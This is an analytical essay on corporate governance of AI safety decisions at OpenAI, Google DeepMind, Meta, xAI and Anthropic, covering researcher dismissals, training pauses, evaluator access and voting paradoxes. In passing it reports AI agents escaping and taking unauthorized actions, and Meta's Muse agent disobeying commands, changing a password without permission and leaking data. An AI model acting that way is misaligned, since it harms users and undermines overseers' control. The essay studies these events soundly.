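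OpenAI has described its reasons only in general terms. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It later described a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that using Signal was against the rules but was not the only reason, and that Wang's access to the email was not in itself a problem. OpenAI has therefore played down two of the reasons the researchers say they heard, without saying which others mattered more.

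All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. The researchers say the article damaged their own effort to agree on limits between companies. They also mention rumors about "a shared board-level memo," which they say nobody had raised with them.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI has not published those policies or its evidence, and none of the three received a written explanation. The deleted messages cannot show whether Korbak was discussing logs that METR was entitled to see or designs that it was not. He and his colleagues also say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while he was working on it, so even a full set of messages might not show whether he broke one.

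The three were known for pressing safety concerns, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that OpenAI was using the inquiry to get rid of them. An honest inquiry that started with the people who chatted privately with Greenblatt would also have reached mostly safety researchers who favored outside scrutiny. It would be more useful to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules for other reasons, such as discussing unreleased models with friends at competitors. Casar's group asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, but the answer would not show this.

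### The letter and the replies

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which all have some responsibility for safety. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and not to use the researchers' dismissal as a pretext for dropping METR. They also asked it not to go ahead with developments that would make models harder to monitor, to reaffirm an open culture, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

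The request for clear rules may matter most for the people who remain. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in pay and shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks a given call to METR carries a one in 10,000 chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $200, which she can ignore. At one in 100, it is $20,000, and she will probably let someone else make the call. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The dismissals could have this effect whatever OpenAI intended, because nobody outside the inquiry knows which conduct to avoid. California's SB 53 would not help much, since it protects reports to officials and superiors but not to a nonprofit like METR.

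One of OpenAI's research leaders replied in an internal memo, which the company gave to NPR, that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. In a public note of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the research leaders said that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter." They agreed that preserving readable reasoning needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said that contracts with outside evaluators were nearly ready. They gave no rules for how staff may talk to outsiders. None of the three bodies appears to have replied in public.

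In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes the real reason for the firing was the concern he had raised for months about losing the ability to see what agents think. Wang urged the remaining employees to "take a stand now." Altman's supporters took a stand in 2023, but they had an offer of jobs from Microsoft.

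### Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, resigned later that autumn and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Without accusing the leadership of bad faith, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise," which he thought natural in people who have succeeded through great confidence. He wanted AI companies to borrow more from fields that know how to handle danger. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to show whether a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

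Both descriptions fit the September pause. After the escape, OpenAI stopped training, found and repaired the flaws, and resumed within 11 days. OpenAI sees this as caution, but Robinson presumably sees the habit he objects to, because the repair came after the escape. Balesni and Korbak's proposals would have bound OpenAI before anything went wrong. However, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts against Robinson's criticism, because it was a response to a test result, not an accident.

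### Why the same company did both

The pauses and the dismissals could both serve the aims of a single actor, so neither alone shows what OpenAI wants. A company that wanted to avoid disasters and keep control of its decisions and designs would stop training when an agent escaped, and would punish staff who talked too freely. OpenAI can decide for itself when to end a pause, but it would give up part of that decision under an agreement with competitors or to an evaluator who can see everything.

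The pauses also served OpenAI's interests more directly, because another escape in September could have harmed the company far more than losing 11 days of training. It had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued, citing at least 80 incidents and accusing the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. OpenAI rejected the charge and said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every large developer has, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

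This explanation is too easy to construct. As Allison objected, almost any set of decisions will look consistent to someone who can choose the goals afterwards.

His explanation based on routine needs fewer assumptions about anyone's motives. A monitoring system raised an alert, and the people responsible stopped the run. Jain's team had a standard, and the model fell below it. A corporate security team looks for unapproved channels and missing messages, and it has no reason to ask whether the person involved was helping an investigation the company had requested. The research managers may have thought Korbak's chats with Greenblatt were useful, while the security team saw a violation. This would explain why the research leaders wrote that they had "championed" the three and were "deeply sad" to lose them. It does not explain why nobody senior overruled the security team, even though dismissing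 three well-known safety researchers less than a month after Altman's pledge was sure to look bad.

The researchers attribute their dismissal to a struggle for influence, and say the leak gave OpenAI an excuse to remove people who were in its way. Executives there have particular reason to worry about staff who take documents to directors, because Altman's dismissal in 2023 began with Sutskever doing so, and Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member. But nothing public connects the two events. Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, signed the July statement on pacing and kept their jobs, as did hundreds of their colleagues. OpenAI also kept working with METR, announcing on 16 November that METR and three other groups would assess its models from inside the company.

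But the terms of that arrangement were narrower than Altman had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, describes its access as "scoped" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Transluce, another of the four, also said it had less access than an employee, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but thought OpenAI appeared to be walking back Altman's pledge. The researchers had feared this. But even before OpenAI dismissed anyone, Glaese had wanted to limit what outsiders could see, so the narrow terms do not show that the dismissals were a pretext.

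Knowing who made each decision would help to choose among these explanations, but public accounts seldom include that information. Decisions all made by one person would fit the single-actor model, while decisions made by separate departments would fit an explanation based on routine.

| Decision | Whom the accounts mention | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep testing at speed before July | Executives, without names | Answered the two employees |
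| Pause training in August and September | Nobody | |
| Restart training on 1 October | Nobody | |
| Call off GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain | Gave the reasons to the press |
| Limit METR's inquiry | Mia Glaese | Asked for protection of intellectual property |
| Dismiss the three researchers | The security team; the head of safety | Examined phones; gave Korbak the news |

Jain is the only person in the table who has publicly explained a decision to stop something, and that decision may not have been hers. Altman presumably approved the halt to the main training runs, the costliest of these steps, since it is hard to imagine a company doing that without its chief executive. If so, Krasner's view of presidents fits OpenAI fairly well, and the safety staff could stop a model when Altman agreed with them. The accounts include no case of them stopping one when he disagreed.

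## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI under parent companies and controlling owners

Outsiders can seldom tell who at OpenAI decided to stop a training run or dismiss a researcher. Three of its competitors have simpler chains of command. Google owns Google DeepMind outright, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds an even larger majority at SpaceX, which owns xAI. If the single-actor model works anywhere, it should work at these companies. Someone who knew what the owner wanted should have been able to predict what the company did.

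### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, later spent years trying to loosen Google's control. They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were researching, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). They considered a legal structure used by nonprofit groups and, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), a partial spin-out. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

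Google's refusal to give up control of DeepMind was easy to predict without knowing its opinions on AI. A parent company has little reason to give away a laboratory it has paid for, and the founders had no votes to force the issue. It is harder to explain why Google negotiated for so long. Perhaps it took the founders' argument seriously, or perhaps it feared losing them if it refused at once. Either way, Google had to bargain even though it fully owned the laboratory.

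In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Hassabis told Mallaby at about that time, "This is wartime." The merger ended any realistic hope of DeepMind separating from Google, because the combined unit now built the models that Google needed to compete with OpenAI. Hassabis also lost the prospect of a legal right to refuse Google anything. But he gained influence over all of Google's AI, and probably had more leverage than as head of a research laboratory, since Google could hardly do without him during that competition.

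### Who reviews safety at Google DeepMind

Four internal bodies now have some responsibility for safety. The table follows the company's own descriptions in Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* and a Google DeepMind post (2025) on preparing for AGI.

| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves the release of models |
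| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president | Checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles; advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Studies the risks of AGI and recommends precautions |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and directors of its parent, Alphabet | Makes recommendations to the board and management |

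Of the four forums, Google describes only Launch Review as approving anything. The other three advise, and the AGI Futures Council, the one closest to Alphabet's board, resembles the executive-dominated ethics board that Hassabis announced in 2021. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the version published in April 2026, judged it an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin. The commentary also objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

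Another weakness of the Responsibility and Safety Council is that it measures projects against principles that Google's management can rewrite, so it can apply them correctly and still approve a project it would have rejected a year earlier.

### How staff received the end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google dropped the weapons pledge from its AI principles by deleting a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue," which had also covered other technologies likely to cause overall harm (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Asked for comment, a spokesperson shared the blog post Hassabis had co-written, which argued that democracies should lead in AI development.

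Several Google employees posted their dismay on Memegen, the company's internal board for jokes and complaints, according to *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (Langley, 2025). One worker quoted in Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025) described a widespread feeling among staff that Google should not be in the "business of war." Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter that mentioned the concerns of current and former employees and asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to explain the new policy in writing. A few posts and one worker's impression are poor evidence of what most staff thought, but this first reaction was much smaller than the Maven petition of 2018.

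Anyone who took the pledge as a statement of Google's aims would have predicted the wrong decision. The Pentagon's growing demand for AI and competitors' willingness to meet it would have been a better basis for a forecast. Hassabis's earlier statements would not have suggested his new position either. He had once sought a legal structure to keep powerful AI out of the hands of one corporation, and he now defended Google's decision to drop a limit on its use. He may have changed his mind about the world, but he had also become responsible for Google's competitive position since 2018.

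### Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes but leave Pichai to run the company. Zuckerberg both controls and runs Meta. According to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, he owns roughly 13% of the company but has 61% of the votes. He has that many votes because he owns nearly all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Out of every 100 Meta shares, his 13 or so carry 130 votes and the other 87 carry one each, so he casts 130 of 217 votes, or about 60%.

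Some investors want to convert Meta to one vote per share within about seven years, and argue that Zuckerberg's control has led to governance failures and large penalties. According to Boardroom Alpha's summary, management replies that the structure lets the company plan for the long term, and that a lead independent director and independent committees provide oversight. The outside investors' proposals all failed at the annual meeting in May 2026 (Barchart, 2026). Zuckerberg can block such proposals even if every other shareholder supports them.

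### Meta's reorganizations

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Zuckerberg put its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Krasner argued that a president controls policy by choosing the people around him, but a president cannot spend this much to recruit one of them. A month later Zuckerberg published a memo about "personal superintelligence," an AI that would serve as everyone's assistant. Wang and Nat Friedman, the new head of AI products, then recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google with pay packages of more than $100 million.

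Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, left in November 2025. NDTV's *Suffocating Management* (2025), relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that he objected to working under Wang and to the change in research priorities. LeCun said he was leaving to found a company that would pursue his own approach to AI. The two explanations are compatible, since he had long doubted that large language models, the focus of Wang's lab, could reach human-level intelligence. Zuckerberg's memo and his choice of Wang made a break with LeCun quite likely.

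Wang reportedly told associates that Zuckerberg's control of the AI work was "suffocating" and slowed his team down. He also disagreed with two of Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth and Chris Cox. Wang wanted to focus on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while they wanted to use Facebook and Instagram data to make products people would use.

In March 2026 Meta created another AI engineering group to improve the data and tools behind its models. It reports to Bosworth, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. Press reports took this as a demotion for Wang, but people at Meta denied it, according to NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role*. In August Wang was still one of the two people Zuckerberg consulted about Meta's most important AI product, so his influence cannot have fallen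 far.

This looks like the bargaining among officials that Allison describes, except that one person, Zuckerberg, could settle every argument. An outsider who knew his aims could have predicted that Meta would spend enormous sums on a personal assistant, but would also have needed to know whom he was listening to at the time to predict which executives would be in charge of what.

Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of Meta's votes and can overrule its staff, but he still needs people who can do the work, and he has to keep hiring replacements from a small pool that his competitors also want. Shanklin (2026) reported in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* that Meta had dropped a reorganization around AI, which would have meant thousands of layoffs, because the AI was not good enough. In the same month, Meta hired Luke Metz, a prominent researcher who had left OpenAI for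 Mira Murati's company and then gone back, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). In November, Santosh Janardhan, who had helped build Meta's data centers since 2009, said he would leave in early 2027, according to Sina's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职* (2026).

### The delay and release of Muse

Muse, the product that Zuckerberg says Meta delayed for safety, is an AI agent that reads a user's email, shops, books travel and makes payments, not one of Meta's similarly named models. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had put off an April launch because it needed more time to improve security, according to BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*. In tests with employees, Muse had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta released Muse on 8 September.

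A week later, while other AI leaders were calling for a joint slowdown, Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that this was unnecessary. In a post that ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) printed in full, he wrote that Meta had spent several months on safety and security because this "was clearly the right thing for people and for us." Meta had done so without first asking its competitors to do the same. He thought every lab already had good reasons to be careful, since people will not want agents that ignore their wishes and companies are liable for the harm their models cause.

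*The New York Times* gave a less flattering account of how the delay ended, which also ran in The Indian Express as *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. In August, Zuckerberg met Wang and Friedman to discuss Instinct, a 14-person startup whose own agent was becoming popular. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said he declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of recent tests in which Muse had misbehaved, once by changing a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had anything to do with the release and pointed to the months of delay.

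Both accounts may be accurate, because they mostly concern different months. Meta held back a product that Shah says it could have released in April. The anonymous sources describe what happened in August, and the spokesperson's reply about the earlier delay does not address their claims.

The rule for Magma's delay, (r − s − d) × H > C, fits this case fairly well if H stands for harm to users instead of a catastrophe. C, the cost of waiting, was small in April because no rival had a popular consumer agent. By August months of work had presumably reduced r, the risk of releasing at once, and Instinct had raised C. One person with unchanged goals could therefore have decided to wait in April and launch in September. But an outsider who knew that Zuckerberg cared about both safety and market share could not have predicted either decision without knowing how he weighed them. Infobae's *Mark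 Zuckerberg ordenó lanzar el asistente de IA de Meta* (2026) reported that investors valued Instinct at $10 billion in late September, four times its value a month earlier. So Meta, worth more than $1.5 trillion, was apparently hurrying to beat a company then worth about $2.5 billion.

After the launch, Meta's employees kept reporting problems on an internal feedback board. One wrote that Muse had sent him bank balances that were not his, and another that it had reminded her of a message on the encrypted messaging service Signal without her permission. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a spokesman told Reuters that these were isolated incidents and that many of the apparent leaks were hallucinations, meaning that the agent had made the information up. People had nevertheless downloaded Muse more than ten million times, which is some evidence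 against Zuckerberg's argument that customers will punish a careless lab.

### Musk, xAI and SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. The SpaceX deal was all-stock and valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion (The Next Web, 2026), so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both companies in each deal.

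At least six of xAI's twelve founders have left. Igor Babuschkin, who later signed the "MisAnthropic" statement, left in August 2025, and Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within days of the SpaceX merger. Their public farewells were friendly, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had lost an argument with Musk. The departures didn't stop the merger or the company's plans to list its shares. Musk could evidently do without any one of them, although losing half its founders may later hurt the quality of a laboratory's models.

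SpaceX filed publicly for a Nasdaq listing on 20 May 2026, with trading expected in late June. Musk held 12.3% of its ordinary Class A shares and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, giving him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). He would also remain chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the nine-member board, according to Echo Wang's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* (2026). SpaceX warned investors that he would be able to choose every director. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders can use their controlling share only if four of the seven agree.

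Musk's need for money would have been a better predictor of the SpaceX listing than his earlier statements. He had long resisted taking the company public, and in 2023 he complained of "immense pressure on a public company to not have a bad quarter," as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But the AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, and analysts expected the listing to raise around $75 billion. Keeping 85.1% of the votes protected Musk from shareholders who might want to replace him, but not from the quarterly pressure he had complained about.

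SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month. That comes to $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The contract helps SpaceX pay its bills but could hurt xAI's chances against a competitor, and nobody but Musk has the votes to decide which should come first.

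## What the cases share and when the single-actor model works

Few frontier developers have an owner with as much control as Musk has at SpaceX. At most of them, several groups can vote on important decisions or withhold something the company needs. The table compares seven decisions.

| Decision | Who wanted what | Formal power | Leverage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Four directors wanted him out; staff, Microsoft and investors wanted him back | The directors | Staff and Microsoft | He returned within five days, without a board seat |
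| OpenAI divides its chips, 2023–24 | Superalignment wanted what OpenAI had promised; other teams wanted the same chips | Management | Sutskever, until November 2023 | Mostly refusals, by the team's account |
| OpenAI changes its corporate form, 2024–25 | Investors wanted the profit cap gone; management's first plan also ended the nonprofit's control | The nonprofit's board and two attorneys general | Investors | The cap went and the nonprofit kept control |
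| Anthropic rewrites its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Its leaders wanted room to keep up with competitors; critics wanted the pledge kept | The board and management | Nobody visible | The pledge went |
| Google signs a classified Pentagon deal, April 2026 | Management wanted the deal; over 600 staff wanted a refusal | Management | Staff, who made no joint threat to leave | Google confirmed the deal the day after their letter |
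| Meta releases Muse, September 2026 | Zuckerberg wanted to launch; by anonymous accounts, two executives knew of recent faults | Zuckerberg | The two executives, who are not known to have used it | Meta released it |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026 | The researchers wanted more outside scrutiny; OpenAI says it was enforcing its rules on sensitive information | Management | Very little on the researchers' side | They lost their jobs, and evaluators got narrower access than Altman had promised |

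In five rows, management held the formal power and got what it wanted. In the OpenAI decisions of 2023 and 2025, it got only part of what it wanted.

### Three forecasts for each decision

An observer could have tried to predict each decision a few weeks ahead in three ways. One was to assume that the company seeks the best commercial and technical position for itself, and pick the option that would bring it the most money, speed or control. Another was to assume that it follows its stated mission, and pick the option its charter or published principles recommend. The third was to treat the outcome as a bargain among everyone with a vote or something to withhold, and expect a result close to what the strongest of them wanted. The position and mission forecasts are both single-actor models, since in each the company has one goal.

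| Decision | Position | Mission | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | Wrong on the dismissal, right on his return | Unclear | Right on his return, if she counted staff and Microsoft |
| Chips for Superalignment | Right | Wrong | Right after November 2023, unclear before |
| OpenAI's corporate form | Right on the cap, wrong on control | Wrong on the cap, right on control | Right on both, if she counted the attorneys general |
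| Anthropic's pledge | Right | Unclear | No clear forecast |
| Google's Pentagon deal | Right | Unclear | Right |
| Muse | Right on the release, no forecast of the date | Unclear | Same as position |
| OpenAI's three researchers | Probably right | Unclear | Right on access, no forecast of the dismissals |

The position forecast does best. It also needs the least information, because an observer can usually guess what would make a company richer or faster without knowing anyone who works there. She would even have had a precedent for the dismissals of October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalls that in April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Still, dismissing three well-known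 safety researchers weeks after promising more openness also hurt OpenAI's reputation, so a company that cared only about its position might have kept them.

Forecasts based on a company's mission never clearly succeed in these cases, mostly because the missions are so broad. In 2023 Toner and OpenAI's executives drew opposite conclusions from the same mission about whether the company's collapse would be acceptable. Anthropic could have argued that either keeping or dropping its pledge to pause served its mission. A goal that can justify both options doesn't help predict which one the company will choose. The mission mattered most in OpenAI's change of corporate form, where two officials had the legal power to enforce it.

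Only the bargain forecast could have got both halves of the 2025 outcome right. An observer could have made it in time, because Delaware's attorney general had opened her review a year before the deal closed. In November 2023, an observer would have needed to know that Microsoft would offer jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, which Microsoft itself had not yet decided. The observer could also have overestimated the staff's influence. Brookings' *Researchers united* attributes AI researchers' influence to their being hard to replace, but that did not help Google's petitioners or the three researchers at OpenAI.

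The position forecast and the bargain forecast agree, and the single-actor model therefore works, when the people who disagree with management have little influence or want almost the same thing. Let *m* be the delay that management wants before a release, *s* the delay that the safety team wants, and *w* the team's influence, from 0 to 1. If they compromise in proportion to their influence, the delay is *m* + *w*(*s* − *m*). Suppose that management wants no delay and the team wants 12 weeks. With an influence of 0.05, the team gets about four days, and an observer who ignored the team would be nearly right. With an influence of 0.5, it gets six weeks. Many decisions, such as whether to dismiss a chief executive, are all or nothing and don't allow this kind of compromise.

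The single-actor model also needs the right goals and the right weight on each. Without those, no one could have forecast the date of Muse's release.

Anyone scoring these forecasts already knows the results, which makes them all look better than they would have at the time. People published a few forecasts before the event, and those are a fairer test.

### Safety while it is cheap

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, has made the best case for the position forecast. He accepts that developers employ many people who sincerely care about safety, and that their research, policies and public statements affect what the companies do. But he thinks this holds only while safety takes a small share of the company's resources. When a safety measure would seriously slow the company down, he argues, the company weakens or drops it, and the people inside find a reason to call that the responsible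 choice.

Ruthenis claims that outsiders will predict a developer's behavior well if they treat it as a single actor that seeks power and spends small sums on safety. He doesn't claim that executives are lying, or that any particular person or department is seeking power. His claim is harder to refute than the argument that investors force developers to maximize profit, because it doesn't depend on what investors demand.

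*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes a related argument to people considering jobs at these companies. It lists changes companies made under competitive pressure, including DeepMind's merger with Google Brain and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. It adds that managers can reassign a safety researcher and fire her if she refuses. It also argues that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit idealistic people who then make its models stronger.

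The refusals of Superalignment's requests, Anthropic's pledge and Google's promise not to build weapons all fit Ruthenis's account. One reply to him is that developers are shorter of time than of chips. Giving 5% of its chips to safety research is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than working 5% more slowly, so a safety team that asks for chips and leaves the schedule alone can get a lot done. But Superalignment asked for chips and by most accounts didn't get them. If the reply is right that losing time is the bigger sacrifice, a voluntary delay should be the hardest thing for Ruthenis to explain.

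The 2023 dismissal is one difficulty for him, and he partly concedes this by calling it a mild exception. The directors removed Altman against the company's commercial interest and then considered handing OpenAI to Anthropic's leaders. He can reply that Altman was back within days, but the outcome might have been quite different if Microsoft had been slower with its offer. A forecast that predicted Altman's return but not his removal would miss the days when control of the company was in doubt.

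Ruthenis also made a testable prediction while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He expected the company to give in, openly or gradually, or the government to destroy it. He said he would think better of Anthropic if it lost the partnership at great cost and remained a frontier developer. The government did cancel Anthropic's contracts and blacklist the company, which went on to the largest stock-market listing in history. Whether the cost was great is debatable. A Pentagon contract of $200 million would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its rate that autumn, though being labeled a supply-chain risk could have cost it far more. A cynic could also say that Anthropic was defending its own power against the government's, but the company still held out and survived, which Ruthenis had not expected.

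### The pauses as a test

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence against Ruthenis's view. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety during the August pause. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the September pause hurt its competitive position. But each pause followed an escape, and another escape might have hurt the company more than pausing did, so a company that cared only about its competitive position could have paused too.

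Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. He said that no security incident or credible worry about one had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

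At least two published forecasts had suggested otherwise. Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, and five weeks later it did. *AI safety has 12 months left*, written before any developer had officially announced a listing, said people had about a year to build safety into the technology before stock-market listings and competition made this "permanently impossible." Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading.

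Neither forecast has failed completely. Eleven days is a short time for shareholders to exert influence, and Anthropic's founders can outvote them anyway. The company had just raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, so it could afford to wait more easily than at almost any other time. The delay was also partial, since Amodei acknowledged, according to UA.News, that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time. Part of the work, such as isolating the computers that train sensitive models and fixing more than 18,000 vulnerabilities, protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public. On the same day, Amodei called for a law that would bind his competitors, and the delay made that request more credible.

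It matters that Ruthenis named his test beforehand, because an ingenious critic can find a selfish motive behind any sacrifice. Another test will come in January, since Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. If Anthropic extended the delay while OpenAI was releasing something better, that would be strong evidence against Ruthenis's account. If it resumed on schedule, outsiders would learn little, because they can't tell whether the security work was finished.

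On the present evidence, he seems right that safety usually gives way when it becomes expensive, and wrong that it always does.

### How consistent people make an inconsistent group

A developer can also behave in a way that no sensible person would, even when its leaders share a goal. Suppose three executives agree to pause training if and only if the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate. They then vote on each condition.

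| Executive | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three executives reason correctly, but the company has decided by majority that the model is dangerous, that the safeguards are inadequate and that training should continue. An outsider who read the minutes might conclude that the company was being reckless or hiding its real motives, though none of the executives was doing either.

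Legal scholars first noticed the puzzle in courts with several judges. List and Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that changing the voting rule doesn't remove it. They considered rules that work for any combination of consistent individual views, count every member equally and treat every question the same way. They proved that no such rule can guarantee that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

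The executives might add a third condition for pausing, that competitors would not use the time to overtake them. If each executive thinks a different condition is unmet, every condition still gets two votes out of three, yet all three executives oppose the pause. List and Pettit gave a similar example about workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device.

List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often the problem should arise. With two questions, each executive can hold four consistent sets of views, so three executives can combine them in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. The contradiction arises in the six combinations where the three executives each hold a different set of views from the table. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance is 6/64, or 9.4%. For a group of 11 it is about 22%. These figures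 are only a rough guide, because executives who read the same reports and talk beforehand don't form their views independently.

A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and letting the rule decide, or by voting only on the pause. In the example, the first procedure produces a pause and the second doesn't, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the outcome. Suppose each executive judges each question correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate, the group pauses 61% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 49% of the time when it votes directly on the pause. If the model is dangerous but the safeguards are adequate, the group pauses needlessly 17% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 11% of the time when it votes directly. A safety framework with fixed thresholds resembles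 voting on the conditions, and a meeting about whether to launch resembles voting on the pause.

The example shows that a company's contradictory behavior is poor evidence of a hidden goal when several people made the decision. It does not show that any AI company has contradicted itself in this way. Nobody has published minutes of such a vote, and most developers probably don't hold one. List and Pettit point out that the problem disappears if one person has the authority to decide, which describes Meta and, most of the time, OpenAI. The example also leaves out conflicting interests, which caused much of the trouble in the seven cases.

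### Conflicts that never become public

All seven decisions are known because somebody complained, sued, resigned, leaked or had to file documents, so they are a biased sample. Suppose a company's safety staff make 100 requests in a year, and management grants 80 and refuses 20. If half the refusals become public but only one grant in 20 does, outsiders hear of ten refusals and four grants. They will think management refuses 71% of requests rather than 20%.

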